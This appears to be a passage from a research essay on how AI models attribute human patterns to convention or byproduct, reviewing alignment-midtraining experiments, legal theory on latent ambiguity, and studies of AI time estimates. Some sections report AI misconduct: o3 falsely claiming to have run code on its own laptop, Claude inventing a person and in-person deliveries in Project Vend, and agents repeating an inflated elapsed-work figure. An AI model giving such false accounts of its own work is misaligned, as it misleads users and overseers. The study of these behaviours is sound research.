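Developers can also build the explanation into the model's background knowledge. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that behave badly only when this token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model then gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The method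 did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, which is simpler. Prompts similar to those used in training could also bring the behaviour back, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

### How much contrary evidence it takes

The argument from Bayes' rule assumed that the examples favour neither explanation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when a few examples favour one. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter that ranks crews by factors such as skill and how recently they worked, or it could choose the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one motive or the other. All copies then received the same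 8,192 examples, in which the charter always favoured the cheapest crew.

When the two motives later called for different crews, the copy with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This supports the cheese result with a much larger model. Most of the researchers work outside the AI companies.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. But in conversation, the first copy still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

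If the documents act like a prior, we should roughly expect so few examples to be able to undo so much training, though Baines and colleagues found it surprising. Six examples that each favour the opposite explanation by ten to one cancel a prior of a million to one.

Real archives may also contain conflicting examples. If some of the reports that engineers emailed while the ticket system was down omit side effects, those reports count against the company's preferred explanation. The earlier calculation suggested that one unrestricted report in 10,000 would have little influence on training. Conflicting examples were 200 times as common in the trading experiment, so the two results are compatible, but neither shows at what rate between the two the influence becomes serious.

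The type of later training matters too. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples, without letting the model reason in writing first, even the model trained on the charter documents came to prefer the cheapest crew. They also report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when a model was later trained to reason. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because those used by Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which their documents also encouraged.

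Most of the favourable results come from developers who tested their own methods, often on their own models. Li and colleagues include Anthropic staff and members of its fellowship programme, and Kutasov and colleagues could test Claude in ways that outsiders cannot repeat. Baines and colleagues, whose results are less favourable, trained only one model for most conditions, and they expect that the leading companies have better methods than the published ones they used. Later training also may not fully replace what came before it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

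### Patterns that nobody noticed

A company that has thought about side effects can explain them to its agent. But the old reports may also leave out the failed repairs that an engineer tried first, and if nobody has noticed the omission, the company won't write documents or example reports about it.

A general explanation could still cover such a case. An agent that has learned that the small box kept all sorts of things out of the reports might start to mention failed repairs as well. The cheese experiment is somewhat encouraging, since its models extended a value from cheese to art. The evidence from Baines and colleagues is less encouraging. Their charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had seen the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a model with 27 billion parameters,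 the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents described those two clauses explicitly, which nobody could do for an unnoticed pattern.

Developers can also search for patterns before they train. Bhalla and colleagues take pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and use a model's internal activity to find concepts that distinguish the two groups. With this method, they found that a widely used open data set made a model easier to talk into breaking its safety rules. The method could find an unnoticed habit if the preferred answers have it more often than the rejected ones, but it would find no difference if neither group ever mentions failed repairs.

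### A direct experiment

These studies compare explanations based on two values, two motives, or good and bad intentions, but none compares a convention with a byproduct. Researchers could use the same methods to test that distinction directly by giving models identical transcripts and two different accounts of how the transcripts came about, then removing the constraint.

Researchers could use the ticket system as the setting, with an invented company so that the models have no earlier associations with it. They would write two sets of documents of equal size. In the convention set, engineers on one team leave side effects out of reports because the team expects to find them in the chat, and another team does the reverse. In the byproduct set, engineers want to include side effects but run out of room. Both sets should mention the 300-character limit so that every model knows about it. Neither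 set should describe a report written without the limit, because that would give away the answer, or mention whether readers want side effects.

All the models would then receive the same fine-tuning on the same short reports, and write new ones under three conditions. If the documents fully determine the attribution, and the percentages from the ticket example hold, the share of reports that list side effects should look like this:

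| Condition | Convention documents | Byproduct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5% | 5% |
| The limit is removed | 5% | 80% |
| The limit stays, but colleagues start listing side effects | Rises | 5% |

The first row shows whether the two groups have learned the same behaviour. If they already differ there, they have learned something other than a cause from the documents. To allow for a small difference, the researchers could subtract each group's first-row figure from its second-row figure and compare the results. With the numbers in the table, the effect of the documents is (80 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 75 percentage points. The third row would show whether the byproduct documents simply make a model more likely to mention side effects.

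Two more groups would be useful. One would get the documents but not the reports, as in the cheese experiment, to show whether the reports contribute anything. The other would get the reports and unrelated documents, to show which attribution the models reach when nobody supplies one. This would also test their inductive bias. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, already use contrasting documents for a related purpose, to detect whether a model's good behaviour comes from a desire for reward.

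The models should do actual repairs with tools and then report on them, since the clerks in the trading experiment endorsed the charter in conversation and ignored it at work. The reports should also share a second omission that no document mentions, such as failed repairs, to see whether the models extend the byproduct explanation to it. Finally, the researchers could add unrestricted reports that contradict the documents, from one in 10,000 up to one in 50, to find the rate at which the models stop following the explanation they were given.

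## The view that there is often no fact to recover

Researchers who invent a company can decide why its engineers leave side effects out of their reports. At a real company there may be no single reason, and nobody may have considered what a longer report should contain. On this view, a pattern often has no true cause to find, so people would do better to ask what they want in the new setting.

### From constraint to expectation

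In the ticket example, a byproduct could turn into a convention as newcomers copied old reports. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006), in *Code*, describes this kind of change in behavior rather than in writing, using the example of reading without anyone keeping track.

Sellers of printed books did not monitor reading because it would have cost too much. To charge by the number of readings, a seller would have had to send a police officer home with each customer. People got used to reading unobserved, and Lessig thinks they would now be shocked to learn that a library was monitoring which books they borrowed. Software that controls access to a text can record its use cheaply, and the legal scholar Julie Cohen has argued that such software must preserve a right to read anonymously. Unobserved reading began as a byproduct of cost, but people have come to expect each other to respect it,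 and some want the law to protect it.

Lessig knew the feeling from his student days in England. In his first week he bought a lot of Scotch as gifts from his college shop. About a week later his tutor called him in and asked whether he had a good reason for buying so much. Lessig was shocked, even though he had bought the bottles openly on his college account and could see that such checks might do good.

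Lessig's shock could mean that he was used to being left alone and had not predicted the question, or that he believed others ought to leave him alone and thought the college should not have asked it. It's hard to tell from the anecdote whether he had moved from the habit to the belief, since he calls the incident a small invasion, if it was one at all. A library's old files would not help to date the same change among readers, because they would contain no reading records from the years when tracking cost too much or from the years when readers would have protested.

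A practice can therefore have two explanations, one for how it started and one for what keeps it going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* makes a related distinction. A norm may persist because it serves some purpose, but that purpose is usually not why it emerged.

This conclusion is too weak to support the view. Even if the engineers' reason changed over the years, there is a fact about what it was in each year. A text-only learner may be unable to tell when the reason changed, but that is the familiar problem of missing evidence.

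### A choice that nobody had to make

Lessig's idea of a "latent ambiguity" is more of a challenge because it concerns cases where even the people who established a practice may have had no answer. A rule has a latent ambiguity when it was clear in its original setting but fits two different values, and a change in technology makes those values lead to different results.

His main example is a hypothetical search by a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another. The FBI releases the worm to look for a classified document that is illegal to possess. The worm scans each hard disk it reaches. If it finds the document, it notifies the FBI, and otherwise it erases itself. It does not slow the computer down, and the owner never finds out about it.

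The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids unreasonable searches. It was a reaction to "general warrants", which had let British officers ransack houses without suspecting anyone in particular. The worm also searches without suspicion, but it doesn't disturb innocent people. Whether the worm is constitutional depends on whether the amendment protects people from all searches without suspicion or only from burdensome ones.

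| Search | Suspicion beforehand? | Burden on the innocent? | If every search requires suspicion | If only burdensome searches do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers search a house named in a proper warrant | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Officers search houses under a general warrant | No | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The worm | No | No | Forbidden | Allowed |

Both explanations fit the first two rows, as they fit the old reports in the ticket system. But the ticket example assumed that the engineers had a reason, even if nobody could learn it from the archive. Lessig suggests that the amendment's drafters had no view about searches that impose no burden, because nobody could carry one out in 1791. If they never thought about it, reading more of their letters would not help, and somebody now has to choose.

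In *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, Lessig (1996) makes the same argument about whether a government may limit how well people can hide their identity. Early American governments set no such limits, partly because they could not, so "there is no original practice there to find". To treat their inaction as a decision to allow unlimited anonymity would be to mistake a byproduct for a rule.

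New technology does not always create this problem. In 1928, the US Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to tap telephones. Chief Justice Taft wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment concerned trespass, and the police had not entered anyone's property. Justice Brandeis replied that the amendment had covered trespass because that was how officials invaded privacy in 1791. To illustrate the disagreement, Lessig supposes that a rule against trespass once protected 90% of private life, but only 50% after people started using telephones. Taft kept the rule and let the protection shrink, while Brandeis wanted to extend the rule to keep the protection at 90%. The Court adopted Brandeis's approach in 1967.

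Lessig calls this approach "translation", and he thinks it works here because the authors had clearly chosen to protect privacy. Translation fails for the worm because there are two values to translate and no record of a choice between them.

Lessig's closest example to the question of convention and byproduct is fair use in copyright law, which lets people use parts of a work without the owner's permission, for instance to criticise it. The law may have left these uses free because charging for each one would have cost too much, or because free use was valuable to the public. Once software can charge for every quotation, only the second reason still applies. Lessig finds support for both reasons in the law and has strong feelings about which is right, but he thinks the best answer may be that nobody had settled the question.

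One objection is that people can have an answer to a question they have never considered. If somebody had described the worm to the amendment's framers, each of them would presumably have said something. But they might have disagreed, and an answer given on the spot is at least partly a new decision. Lessig makes a similar point about a defendant's right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In 1791, a defendant who faced a witness could also be seen by that witness, but a camera and a screen now let the defendant see the witness without being seen. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this one-way confrontation can be enough when there are strong reasons for it. Lessig likes the result but doubts that it came from the framers, who might well have disagreed about the question.

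The same applies to an engineer who is asked what she would write without the 300-character limit. She might report a preference she has had for years, or she might make up her mind as she answers. Her answer is useful either way, but in the second case it isn't evidence about why she wrote the old reports as she did.

### Vehicles in the park

Written rules can have this difficulty too, even though somebody chose the words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning if people are to communicate, but that around this core is a "penumbra" of cases to which the word neither clearly applies nor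 clearly fails to apply. New inventions keep adding to these cases, and for each case "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought even the core was less secure than this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a Second World War truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep out a monument. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller concluded that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

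Past decisions cannot substitute for a rule's purpose. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes what might happen if judges relied on the features of earlier cases. If every vehicle in those cases had four wheels, travelled on land and could carry a person, judges who took these as the defining features would ban wheelchairs and let helicopters land. Other features, such as making a lot of noise, could fit the earlier cases just as well and would give the opposite answer about both. A model that learns from old reports is in a similar position, made harder because the engineers' practice may have no official wording.

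Adding rules about how to interpret the rule can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of a later book, Hart notes that such rules also use general terms, which need interpreting in turn. If the ticket company told its agent to include "anything a reader would need to know", the agent would still have to decide whether a failed repair counts.

The doubt about roller skates in Hart's example comes from a vague word, and a clearer word would remove it. Defining "search" more carefully would not settle Lessig's worm case, because the doubt there is about what the rule is for. Both kinds of doubt often occur together, though. To decide about roller skates, a judge may have to ask whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to keep people from being run over.

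### Why the cause does not settle what to do

Even if we knew that the engineers left out side effects only because of the 300-character limit, it wouldn't follow that the agent should write longer reports. That conclusion also requires a premise about what is good for the people who read them.

A byproduct can protect something valuable that nobody set out to protect. Suppose the engineer on duty reads 40 reports each morning. At 300 characters each, they come to about 2,000 words and take her around eight minutes. If the agent writes 3,000 characters each time, they take her nearly an hour and a half. The limit may have been an accident of how somebody built the database, but it also kept the reports short enough for her to read them all. Lessig makes this point about fair use, arguing that anyone who values free use should be troubled to lose it, even if it existed only because older technology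 was imperfect.

Conventions can be bad. An example would be an understanding among the engineers to keep quiet about their own outages. Hart observes that rules can confer rights without being just, and gives a master's rights over his slaves as an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Leibo and colleagues treat shared standards of appropriate behaviour as a way for people to live together, but acknowledge that these standards can also stabilise bad behaviour.

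So the rule of keeping conventions and dropping byproducts is too simple. It has some merit as a default, because breaking a convention disappoints people who were relying on it, and nobody relies on a byproduct in that way. But people can rely on a byproduct's effects, as the engineer on duty does, and a convention that mainly protects the people who follow it may be worth dropping.

### Asking people what they would do

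Those who think the causal question is worth asking can reply that most cases are not like the worm. According to the Pomona notes, Hart accused his opponents of exaggerating how indeterminate the law is, since a hard case about roller skates doesn't make the rule unclear about cars. Similarly, it is fairly clear why telegraph customers left out "the". If the writers are still alive, somebody can ask them why they wrote as they did.

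The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes shared practices by whether people's behaviour depends on what they believe about others. Each person would follow a shared custom whatever the others did. With a social norm, as Bicchieri and Sontuoso explain in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, people prefer to conform only if they believe that others will follow the practice (an empirical belief) and that others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). A convention in Bicchieri's sense depends on beliefs about what others do, and people can want to follow it without any pressure. "Convention" as defined earlier covers some practices of both kinds.

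For the ticket system, the company could ask each engineer whether she would start listing side effects if her colleagues did, and whether she would if they kept leaving them out but no longer minded her listing them. Both questions imagine a change in the norm while the limit stays the same. Bicchieri's test doesn't identify byproducts by itself, because a custom can have many causes, so the company should also ask what she would do if only the limit changed. Her answers should depend on her colleagues if the omission is a convention, and on the limit if it is a byproduct. If neither change would make a difference, she is acting from habit or has reasons of her own.

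Different engineers may give different answers. *Norms in the Wild*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bicchieri's book of the same name, quotes her as saying that customs can become social norms and vice versa. The review adds that one practice could be both at once, with some people following it for their own reasons and others because they think it is expected.

The company can still measure a mixture of causes, and the mixture can matter a good deal. Suppose that 12 of 20 engineers leave out side effects for lack of room, while the other eight will list them once more than half of the team does. When the limit is removed, the 12 start listing side effects. They make up 60% of the team, so the other eight follow. If instead only eight had left them out for lack of room, just those eight, or 40% of the team, would start listing them, and the other 12 would still leave them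 out. A modest difference in the mixture therefore determines whether all of the engineers or fewer than half of them list side effects. An observer who called the practice either a convention or a byproduct would miss this.

The answers may also be misleading, because people sometimes mispredict what they would do and can be wrong about each other. Every engineer might privately want side effects in the reports but believe that the rest of the team would disapprove, a situation researchers call pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri's test would correctly show that the omission depends on what the engineers expect of one another, but those expectations would be false, and the practice might end as soon as the engineers discussed it.

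The company could also ask whether people would object if the pattern stopped, but this is a poor way to identify the cause. The engineer on duty would object to long reports even though the earlier reports were short only as a byproduct. Another engineer might object because long reports break with how the team does things. The company has to ask them why they object, because the two reasons call for different remedies. A short summary at the top would satisfy the first engineer but perhaps not the second.

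### When the cause is useful

Knowing the cause is most useful when people already agree about what they want. In *A diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri applies her framework to child marriage, which campaigners already know is harmful, and where they need to measure whether their efforts are working. A family that marries off a daughter because it cannot afford to keep her may need money, while a family that fears what the neighbours would think may need to see the neighbours change too. Similarly, a manager who wants her engineers to list side effects can give them a bigger box if they lacked space, but may have to persuade the team together if leaving side effects out was a convention.

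Knowing the cause of a pattern can also substitute for asking people what they want, when they are hard to consult and nothing else of value depends on the pattern. Someone who turns old telegrams into ordinary prose can safely put back articles like "the", because the customers left them out to save money and would presumably have liked to include them for free.

Neither use applies to a latent ambiguity. If the engineers never considered reports without a limit, and readers now disagree about whether completeness matters more than brevity, more research on the old reports only delays the decision. The same is true if everyone accepts the history but disagrees about whether the result was worth having.

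Someone then has to decide, and Lessig worries that translation can let them present a new choice as deference to an old one. In his 1996 article, he asks judges to translate firmly where the original value is clear. Where it isn't, they may leave the matter to elected lawmakers, but they should say openly that the question is new and explain what is at stake. The ticket agent could likewise put the side effects in a separate file for now and tell the manager that nobody has decided where they belong, rather than claim that the engineers already had.

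## What AI agents do when human limits no longer apply

When someone writes that a repair took all afternoon, the duration depends on how fast people read, type and think. Human text contains a huge number of such durations. An AI agent that recognizes them as byproducts of human speed should not expect its own repairs to take all afternoon.

Researchers can test this by asking a model how long a task will take it and then timing the task. If text contains enough evidence, a model should correct for its own speed without help. If inductive bias determines the model's estimate, models may differ for no obvious reason. If later training determines it, a lot will depend on whether developers showed the model its own running times.

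### Guesses before the work starts

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, such as summarising a text or debugging code. Before each task, the model estimated in seconds how long it would take. Garikaparthi then measured the time from the request to the end of the response, which ranged from 1 to 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to real time | Correlation with real time |
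|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. The two small open models did not overestimate overall, but their estimates had no significant correlation with the real times. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.79 times the real duration on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. A model would show this pattern if it gave roughly the same estimate for every task.

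Garikaparthi also asked four models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, a coding task labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11 pairs, while the other three models scored close to 50%. GPT-5 may have judged by difficulty, which usually works for people, but a model's time depends mostly on how much text it generates. This evidence is weaker than it looks because four models were tested. Random guessing would produce a score as low as GPT-5's 3.3% of the time, so the chance that at least one of four models would score that low is about one in eight.

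These tasks were very short, and the OpenAI models are old. In 2026, another group of researchers timed coding agents on 235 tasks, many of them much longer, from 18 benchmarks. The group has published its results informally, ahead of a full paper. It ran Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, each company's own software. On runs that scored at least 95%, Fable 5's predictions were 3.1 times too long and Sol's were 9.9 times too long. Both models overestimated short tasks the most, and some of their predictions for long tasks were about right.

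An earlier experiment by the same group shows that an average can mislead. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild existing programs, and both models usually guessed a run time of about an hour and a half. Claude's runs took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked good, while GPT-5.5's took 17.5 minutes. But when the real time doubled, Claude's guess rose by only about 18% and GPT-5.5's by about 14%.

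### Part of the way from human to machine

The researchers also ran 4,100 sessions in which they asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Both Fable 5 and Sol expected a human expert to need three to four times as long as they would themselves. By comparison, a simple rewording, replacing "complete" with "finish", changed the answers by only around 10%.

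The models therefore don't simply apply human durations to themselves, but they don't correct them far enough either. To get a rough idea of how far they go, let *h* be a model's estimate for a human expert, *s* its estimate for itself, and *a* the time it really takes. If the model starts from *h* and ought to end up at *a*, the share of the distance it covers, on a logarithmic scale, is

ln(*h*/*s*) / ln(*h*/*a*).

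The share would be 0% for a model that gave the human figure as its own time and 100% for one that predicted its own time correctly. If *h*/*s* is 3.5, then Fable 5, with an *s*/*a* of 3.1, has an *h*/*a* of about 11 and a share of about 53%. Sol, with an *s*/*a* of 9.9, has an *h*/*a* of about 35 and a share of about 35%.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the estimates for humans came from different sessions than the timed runs and the models may not start from a human figure at all. The correction also grew with task length. The models expected to be no faster than a person on short tasks but about ten times as fast on long ones. In one extreme case, Fable 5 predicted that rebuilding a program called LuaJIT would take a human 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, and that it would need 480 minutes itself. That equals an eight-hour human working day, which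 has no bearing on how long a program can work, though 480 minutes may just be a round number of hours.

Both models expected to be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent". *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern from nine evaluations of how models describe their own behaviour. The descriptions mostly fitted AI assistants in general, and asking in the first person made them more favourable but no more specific to the model. This suggests that the models may adjust only partially because they correct for being an AI, using whatever their training data contains about AI systems, but not for the speed at which they themselves run.

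### Too many minutes but too few tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, seem to have found the opposite. They had five models solve box-pushing puzzles, search for information, fix software and manage a simulated warehouse. Each model finished its run without a budget limit, and the researchers then replayed the run to it one step at a time. At every step, the model had to give a range for how much more of its budget the task would use, or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and kind of task, the model underestimated the remaining use more often than it overestimated it.

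The budget consisted of tokens in the first three environments, and of money, storage space and simulated weeks in the warehouse. None of these is the agent's own running time, so the two results can both be true. Leaving aside time spent waiting for tools,

running time = number of tokens / tokens per second.

Suppose a job takes 40,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second, or 500 seconds. An agent that expects to use 30,000 tokens has underestimated the token count by a quarter. If it also assumes it produces only 10 tokens per second, it will predict 3,000 seconds, which is six times too long. The researchers who timed the coding agents found that models tend to underestimate how fast they generate text.

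"The model learned it from people" could explain an error in either direction, so it explains very little until somebody says in advance which human pattern should carry over to which quantity. People are slow compared with computers, which fits the overestimates of time. They also tend to expect their projects to need less time than they do, a bias called the planning fallacy, which fits the underestimates of tokens.

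Lin and colleagues also tested whether training could correct the estimates. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on records of the box-pushing puzzles and then applied reinforcement learning. Its ranges included the true remaining budget 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. But models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the first. Later training can give a model information about its own resource use, but in these experiments little of that information transferred to other tasks.

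### A laptop and a blazer

A model can also describe itself as doing things that only a person could do. In 2025, Chowdhury and others at the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also described mistakes it had supposedly made there, such as miscopying a number that was split across two lines of the screen.

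The other case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude referred on 31 March to a deal with a nonexistent person called Sarah. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". When the date came up, it explained the episode as an April Fool's joke that somebody had played on it.

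It is unclear how often current models make such claims. Anthropic ran a second phase of the shop with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and its December 2025 report mentions the blazer but no repeat of the episode. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the company also changed the instructions and tools, and the first episode happened only once. *Not What, But How* (2026) lists nine human-like cues for auditors to look for in a model's responses, including references to personal history, such as childhood memories. Counting that cue in agents' work could give a better, though approximate, measure of how often they make impossible claims.

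Milder cases are harder to classify than a model's claim to own a MacBook, which no style of writing requires. When somebody asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This phrasing could be a byproduct of human authors having bodies, or a convention of writing about biology for a general audience, where "we" is usual. As with other effects of having a body, we can't tell the two apart from human text, so a model that writes "our ancestors" may only be following the style of popular science.

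*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) suggests that developers probably designed much of AI models' human-like language to please users, including polite phrases and expressions of empathy. Vivid descriptions of inner experience may instead have emerged unintentionally from training on human text. An apology for a slow reply could therefore come from human text or from a deliberate product decision, and the apology alone wouldn't show which.

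### A character with human habits

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose an explanation for both the laptop and the blazer. In their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting what people write requires some idea of who they are. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, the one users talk to. Most characters in the training text are human, so the model sometimes fills in the Assistant's details as if it were a person. A human expert who had checked the code would probably have done so on her own computer.

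Their best evidence is work by Lu and others, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly the model acts as an assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end can make a model act as if it were not an AI, and emotional conversations can cause a similar drift without any deliberate push. Something like this may have happened in the shop, but no one has published measurements of Claude's internal activity during the episode.

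On this account, a model might carry over a human pattern even if it has learned that the pattern is a byproduct. In the causal models from earlier, a byproduct follows the rule *g*(*K*, *V*), where *K* is the production constraint. A model might learn that rule and still use the human value for *K*, because it is predicting a character who has human limits. Its behaviour would then fit the convention explanation. A clear statement that the limit is gone might be enough to correct it, but the same statement would not change the behaviour of a model that had learned the pattern as a convention.

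The persona selection model also suggests two ways partial adjustment could happen. The Assistant might be a single character who works somewhat faster than a person. Or the language model might assign some probability to a human-speed character and some to a machine-speed one, and so sometimes predict a human duration and sometimes a machine's. In the second case, repeated answers to the same question should form two clusters, with few answers between them. Checking this requires the individual answers, because both possibilities could produce the same average.

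The persona selection model fits too many possible behaviours, because the characters it allows include fictional AIs as well as people. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and mentioned a secret goal in it, Claude continued with a plan to make paperclips, a cliché from stories about dangerous AI. The account can explain both this and the blazer after the fact, but it doesn't predict when each kind of character will appear. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the language model's limited ability to play its part. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

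### Clocks, rewards and software

A model could also get its running time wrong simply because it has no clock. Garikaparthi points out that a model may have information about how long tasks take people, and its prompt may include the current time, but it cannot observe its own speed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 on a home computer, and nothing in the prompt indicates which is running the model.

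The evidence on memory supports this. When Garikaparthi asked GPT-4o how long it had just taken, its answer was 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On longer tasks with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes. A person would be unlikely to report refactoring old code in 30 seconds, so this answer looks more like a guess from a system without the relevant information than like a human duration.

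The group that timed the coding agents tested this more directly by copying each finished session and removing information from the copies. When the agents could see the elapsed time, they were almost always right. With just their usual tools, they were off by only a few percentage points, because their logs were full of timestamps. They did much worse as plain models reading a transcript, and their errors doubled when the researchers also deleted every mention of time.

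So a missing clock explains a good deal about estimates made after the work. It explains less about predictions, because a well-informed person has no clock reading then either and has to rely on experience of similar jobs. It also doesn't explain why the large models' predictions were too long rather than too short, and it has no bearing on the MacBook.

Reward could explain the laptop claim. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader may give credit for an answer that appears careful, without being able to check whether the model ran the code. Training would then make such claims more common, wherever they came from originally. Reward is a less obvious explanation for o3's claims that had no apparent benefit. One user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents, when the whole reply had taken 36 seconds. No user would believe this, or be happier with the answer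 if they did. But a habit that earned reward in training could persist in conversations where it serves no purpose.

Comparing the model across training stages would help separate the two explanations. If it made such claims as often before reinforcement learning as after, the persona explanation would be enough. If the claims became common only during reinforcement learning, and mostly on tasks where the grader could not check the work, reward would be the better explanation. Both could also contribute, with the model learning the claim in pretraining and reward making it frequent.

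The software around a model matters too. In the shop, according to the technology site KnowTechie, researchers suspected that Claude became confused either because it had false information about the Slack channel it used or because it had been running for days without a break. Anthropic saw the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models can be over very long contexts, not as a prediction of widespread identity crises, according to Vending Times, a trade publication. Both suspected triggers are compatible with the persona selection model, since either could push a model away from its usual character.

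The software's influence is easier to trace in the time estimates. Moving Fable 5 and Sol between Claude Code and Codex hardly changed their predictions but changed how they worked. Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, where it tended to stop after half an hour, almost regardless of the task. The overestimate is the predicted running time divided by the actual one, so software that stops a model early makes the overestimate larger. This probably accounts for part of the gap between Fable 5's overestimate of 3.1 and Sol's of 9.9, so one can't conclude from the gap that Sol corrects less for being a machine.

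### From a wrong estimate to a norm

A model that overestimates how long its work will take has carried over a description of how people work. The claim that the model treats a byproduct as a norm is stronger. It would require the model to act on the description when it no longer applied, for instance by stopping when a person would want to stop, or by disapproving of an agent that kept going.

There is little evidence on how agents act, and some of it points the other way. In the second phase of the shop, Anthropic gave Claude a manager named Seymour Cash, which was another copy of the model. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". People end such conversations because they need to sleep. The agents had no such limit and carried on until Anthropic changed their prompts. This is only an anecdote, but the human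 pattern of ending conversations at night seems to have disappeared along with the need for sleep.

Agents copy each other's time estimates. In logs from a group of AI agents that has worked together since April 2025, an agent that had seen another's estimate of a duration typically gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it had not. In one exchange, an agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third soon repeated it. The figure spread because others had used it, which is one feature of a convention. But an agent without a clock also has good reason to treat another agent's figure as evidence of how much time has passed.

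To test for a norm, researchers would first have to rule out ignorance. They could give an agent a clock, its own speed in tokens per second, and the running times of similar jobs it had done before. If its predictions of how long its work would take then became accurate, the earlier errors would have come from missing information. They could then show it another agent's report of finishing a large repair in two minutes, with checks proving that the repair was complete. An agent that still objected to the speed, or kept padding its own work to fill an afternoon, would be treating a human duration as a standard. Researchers should also vary only how long the other agents work, to see whether the agent adjusts to match them, as it would if it were following a convention.

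## Which alignment-relevant behaviours depend on the attribution

An agent that expects a two-minute repair to take all afternoon may annoy its users but will rarely hurt anyone. Human habits such as mostly leaving strangers alone, taking days to approve requests, and avoiding certain subjects matter more because they protect people, whether or not anyone intended that. If people have these habits only because of human limits, an agent without those limits may not keep them.

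The ticket example gave five conditions for the reason behind a pattern to matter, the first being a real change in the limit. Some of these habits meet more of the conditions than others.

### Leaving strangers alone

Most people leave traces in public, such as a court record, a race result, a staff page or an old forum account, but hardly anybody gathers all of a stranger's traces. People may hold back because they think it is wrong and expect others to think so too, which would make the restraint a convention, at least in the sense that societies could draw the line in different places. Or they may hold back because the work would take days, which would make it a byproduct. An agent that attributes the restraint to the work involved would profile anyone a user is curious about, while one that attributes it to a convention would need a reason first.

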